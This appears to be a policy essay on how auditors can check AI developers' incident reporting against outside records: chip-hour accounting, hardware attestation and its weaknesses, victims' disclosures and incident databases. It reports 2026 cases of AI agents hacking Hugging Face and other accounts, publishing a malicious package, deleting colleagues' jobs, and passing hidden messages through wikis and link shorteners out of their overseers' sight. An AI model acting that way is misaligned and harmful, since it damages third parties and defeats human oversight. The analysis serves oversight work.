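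When a company must send reports to an outside body, a regulator can check the company's count against the recipient's. Anthropic says it submitted 15,079 reports between January and June 2026 to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. The three categories that Anthropic lists under its total add up to 14,825, so an auditor would ask about the other 254. The page probably just omits a category, or there is some similarly minor explanation. If NCMEC's count matched Anthropic's total, that would confirm only that the reports arrived, not that Anthropic had reported everything it should have.

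Cloud providers bill developers for machine time and record network connections. These records are more independent than the developer's own, but not fully independent, since Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. Google and Meta also run their own data centres, so for much of their work there is no outside provider to ask.

### Accounting for computing power

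Running a model uses chips, whether or not anyone logs its transcripts. An auditor can multiply the number of chips by the hours in a month, then subtract idle time, repairs and every job on the scheduler's list. Any chip-hours left over are unexplained computing. The chip maker's sales records and electricity meter readings can help confirm that the company has counted the chips in all its buildings.

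Comparing the job list with the total chip-hours available works for detecting large omissions. A company with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it ran 500 of them on unlogged work all month, 360,000 chip-hours, or 5 percent, would be missing from the job list.

Comparing chip-hours with OpenAI's list of jobs would not have found the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Suppose that 1,200 agents each wrote five million tokens, and that one chip produces 1,000 tokens a second. The agents would have used about 1,700 chip-hours, or 0.02 percent of the month's total, which is well below any plausible measurement error. Their runs were also on the list, so the hours would have matched even if measured perfectly.

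Frontier developers already count training operations, because several laws apply only above 10^26 of them. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed a more ambitious check. Chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they held in memory, and inspectors would later collect fingerprints from a sample of chips. The developer would have to show that each one came from a training run it had declared. Shavit designed the scheme to verify limits on training, and it would reveal little about how a finished model behaves. It has not become an industry practice.

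### What a chip can attest

Hardware-backed attestation answers a narrower question than compute accounting, namely which software a particular machine is running. It works in four steps:

1. When the machine starts, its hardware hashes the software it loads.
2. The auditor sends a fresh random number, so that the machine cannot reuse an old answer.
3. The chip signs the hash and the random number with a secret key that it has held since manufacture.
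4. The auditor checks the signature with the manufacturer, and compares the hash with that of an approved version.

If the approved version includes the monitoring, a machine that runs the model without it will give a different hash. But in the contractor gap, the classifiers were off because of a setting, and the approved software would presumably have included the option to exempt internal traffic. The check would therefore have missed the gap unless the hash also covered the settings.

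Parts of this technology are mature. Nvidia has built attestation into its data-centre chips since the H100 generation, and Apple has used it since 2024 to protect some AI requests that iPhones send to its servers. For these requests, the phone will not send data to a server whose software is not in a public log.

Both uses protect customers from whoever runs the servers, but neither was designed for a regulator who distrusts a company that has engineers, workshops and unlimited physical access to the machines. In October 2025, academics published TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret signing keys from current Intel machines. Anyone with such a key can forge an attestation statement. For now, attestation is good at catching a server that an honest developer has forgotten, but it is much less reliable against a dishonest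 one. None of the three state AI laws requires attestation. An auditor also needs a complete list of chips, because attestation covers only the machines that the auditor checks.

### When victims notice first

An agent that breaks into another company's systems leaves records there. In July 2026, Hugging Face noticed its intruders before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses a language model to sort its security signals, and a combination of these signals exposed the attack.

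Hugging Face could see more than 17,000 actions by the attacker but not who was behind them. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement and wrote that it did not know which model was responsible. The first models it tried for analysing the attack refused because their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so it switched to a Chinese model that it could run itself. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models that refused as Anthropic's. A developer's safeguards can therefore hinder victims who would otherwise expose failures like this one.

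Neither company's record was complete. OpenAI named the software through which the agents had reached the internet, but Hugging Face did not. OpenAI also found that its models had got into four accounts on four other services, and said it would notify the owners.

To match attacks to developers' records faster, a regulator could require every frontier developer to search its logs for the addresses, account names and file hashes from an attack within a day or two of a victim publishing them. According to the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company made the connection four days after Hugging Face's announcement, and only after a separate alert.

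Nobody should depend on victims to notice intrusions, however, since the two that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed theirs. Claude had got in by basic methods such as exploiting weak passwords. An organisation with weak passwords probably doesn't watch its systems closely either, so agents that look for easy targets will tend to find the victims least likely to notice them.

Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public registry of software packages. PyPI removed it automatically after about an hour, by which time 15 real systems had run it. But the removal did not lead anyone to Anthropic, which told PyPI's staff about the incident after its own review.

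### The ten undisclosed sites

Outsiders with no access to internal records found the most extensive AI misbehaviour of 2026 that a developer had not disclosed. On September 4, a group called the Nightingale Collective reported that OpenAI's agents had used DseWiki, a dormant German programming wiki, as a message board. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports roughly 17,000 posts on a site that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.

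Five days later, a Reuters investigation by Satter and Seetharaman, *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, reported that the agents had used at least ten more sites. Satter and Seetharaman reviewed the findings of six individuals or groups. One researcher counted 18 new sites, another at least ten, and the Nightingale Collective 23. The sites included other wikis, text-storage sites and the link shorteners of Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto. Most of the investigators had searched for text, usernames or unusual questions that also appeared on the German wiki, such as queries about cancer rates in Iowa. Some traced activity to Microsoft's cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses.

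Agreement among six groups is weaker evidence than six independent findings would be, because many of the groups started from the same wiki data and used similar methods. Microsoft's cloud also has many other customers. Reuters could not verify every site, and Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reported that most finds were only a handful of posts and that researchers had not traced most of the new sites to any company.

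Other evidence supports Reuters' report that OpenAI's agents used outside websites for unauthorised communication. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents used universities, wikis, and text‑sharing sites* (Nolan, 2026) describes a public statistics page at Vanderbilt that logged tens of thousands of visits to a single news address, along with the agents' queries. OpenAI's August report had already said that agents sometimes passed messages during training by encoding them in web addresses on a shared page, though it called such cases rare and named no sites. After Reuters published its story, the University of Toronto said that OpenAI had contacted it about possible activity on its site, according to a later version of the story, *OpenAI's rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorised comms* (Geo News, 2026).

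The same swarm therefore very likely used more than ten other sites. OpenAI certainly ran the agents on the German wiki, as it has acknowledged, and probably ran those on the other sites. Their behaviour was closer to spam than to hacking. Researchers believe this swarm was separate from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because these agents had permission to browse the web, though apparently not to post on it.

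OpenAI did not tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used or why it had not disclosed the activity. It said it was reviewing agent activity more broadly and had so far found nothing else as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face attack. It also promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the incident fits neither of the categories for which the EU Code sets deadlines, which are security breaches and serious harm.

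Some of OpenAI's own investigators wanted to look more closely at the wider pattern while the company kept quiet about the German wiki, according to a Reuters report quoted by the blogger Simon Willison. Representative Pat Ryan complained that OpenAI refused to answer when he and a colleague asked, after the July attack, whether it knew of similar cases (Fortune, 2026). Without the wiki's edit history, their question might have gone unanswered.

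### Users, researchers and incident databases

The man who hosts DseWiki said its operator had spent hours cleaning up after the agents, but a volunteer deleting strange posts had no obvious way of knowing that an AI company was responsible. Ordinary users can report a bad answer to the developer, which decides what to do with the report, and few would think of writing to a regulator.

Security researchers know better what to look for. In thezvi's reading of Anthropic's August risk report, the UK's AI Security Institute is much better than the company's other methods at finding new ways past Anthropic's safeguards. Other developers can help too. OpenAI's disclosure, for example, prompted Anthropic to search its own records. The Next Web had earlier linked breaches at three AI labs to a single vendor, so an evaluation contractor that finds a fault for one client should have to tell its other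 clients.

Public incident databases collect such cases, mostly from the press. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) is an entry dated September 6, two days after the researchers' report and months after the activity began. Its summary, labelled as AI-generated, treats the wiki agents and the Hugging Face attackers as one group that had escaped containment, contrary to what the researchers believe. More generally, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that reporting based on public data leaves out sensitive material, such as an agent's chain of thought or browsing history, that investigators need to work out why an incident happened.

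Nobody knows what share of AI incidents these databases miss, but evidence from medicine suggests it could be large. A 2006 review of 37 studies by Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir found a median under-reporting rate of 94 percent for drug side effects, even though doctors have an established system for reporting them. AI incidents are probably harder to recognise, so the number of incidents in a database is best treated as a minimum.

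An auditor can still use the entries as test cases. If outsiders have documented 20 incidents involving one developer, and its monitoring flagged 12 of them before they became public, its detection rate for those incidents is 60 percent. Because a developer could add alerts after reading public reports, it should have to show, from a log sealed before publication, that its alerts came first. The detection rate is probably lower for incidents that attract less attention.

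### Which failures an outside record exposes

Reconciliation is best at finding coverage gaps, because it can reveal requests that the monitoring ignored for any reason, as long as another system counted them. Victims and outside researchers can expose missed detections, since they see what the model did to them regardless of how the classifier scored it. They cannot tell whether the developer missed an alert or dismissed one, so regulators would still need to examine the alert queue to find out.

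Outside records are also strong evidence of a withheld incident. A regulator can compare public cases with the reports it has and ask about any that are missing, although the developer may answer that the law did not require a report. Comparing counts can reveal a deleted record, but catching an edited one requires comparing its contents with the other party's copy. The Office of Rep. Casar complained to Anthropic that, without the logs, its claims about its safeguards were "an assertion no one outside Anthropic can evaluate." A victim's records cannot replace those logs.

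Some traffic is too varied for its records to match exactly across systems. One request to an agent can start dozens of helper agents and thousands of model calls, which the billing system measures in tokens, the cluster in chip-hours and the network in bytes. The ratios between these units change with every model and task, so the auditor has to accept a difference of perhaps a few percent, which is enough to hide a small group of unrecorded agents. Identifiers shared across the systems help only if every helper agent carries one.

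Other failures leave no outside record to compare with the developer's own. When an agent deleted colleagues' jobs on Anthropic's computing cluster, only people inside the company could have noticed. If a chatbot explains to a customer how to grow a dangerous bacterium, the only outsider who knows is the customer.
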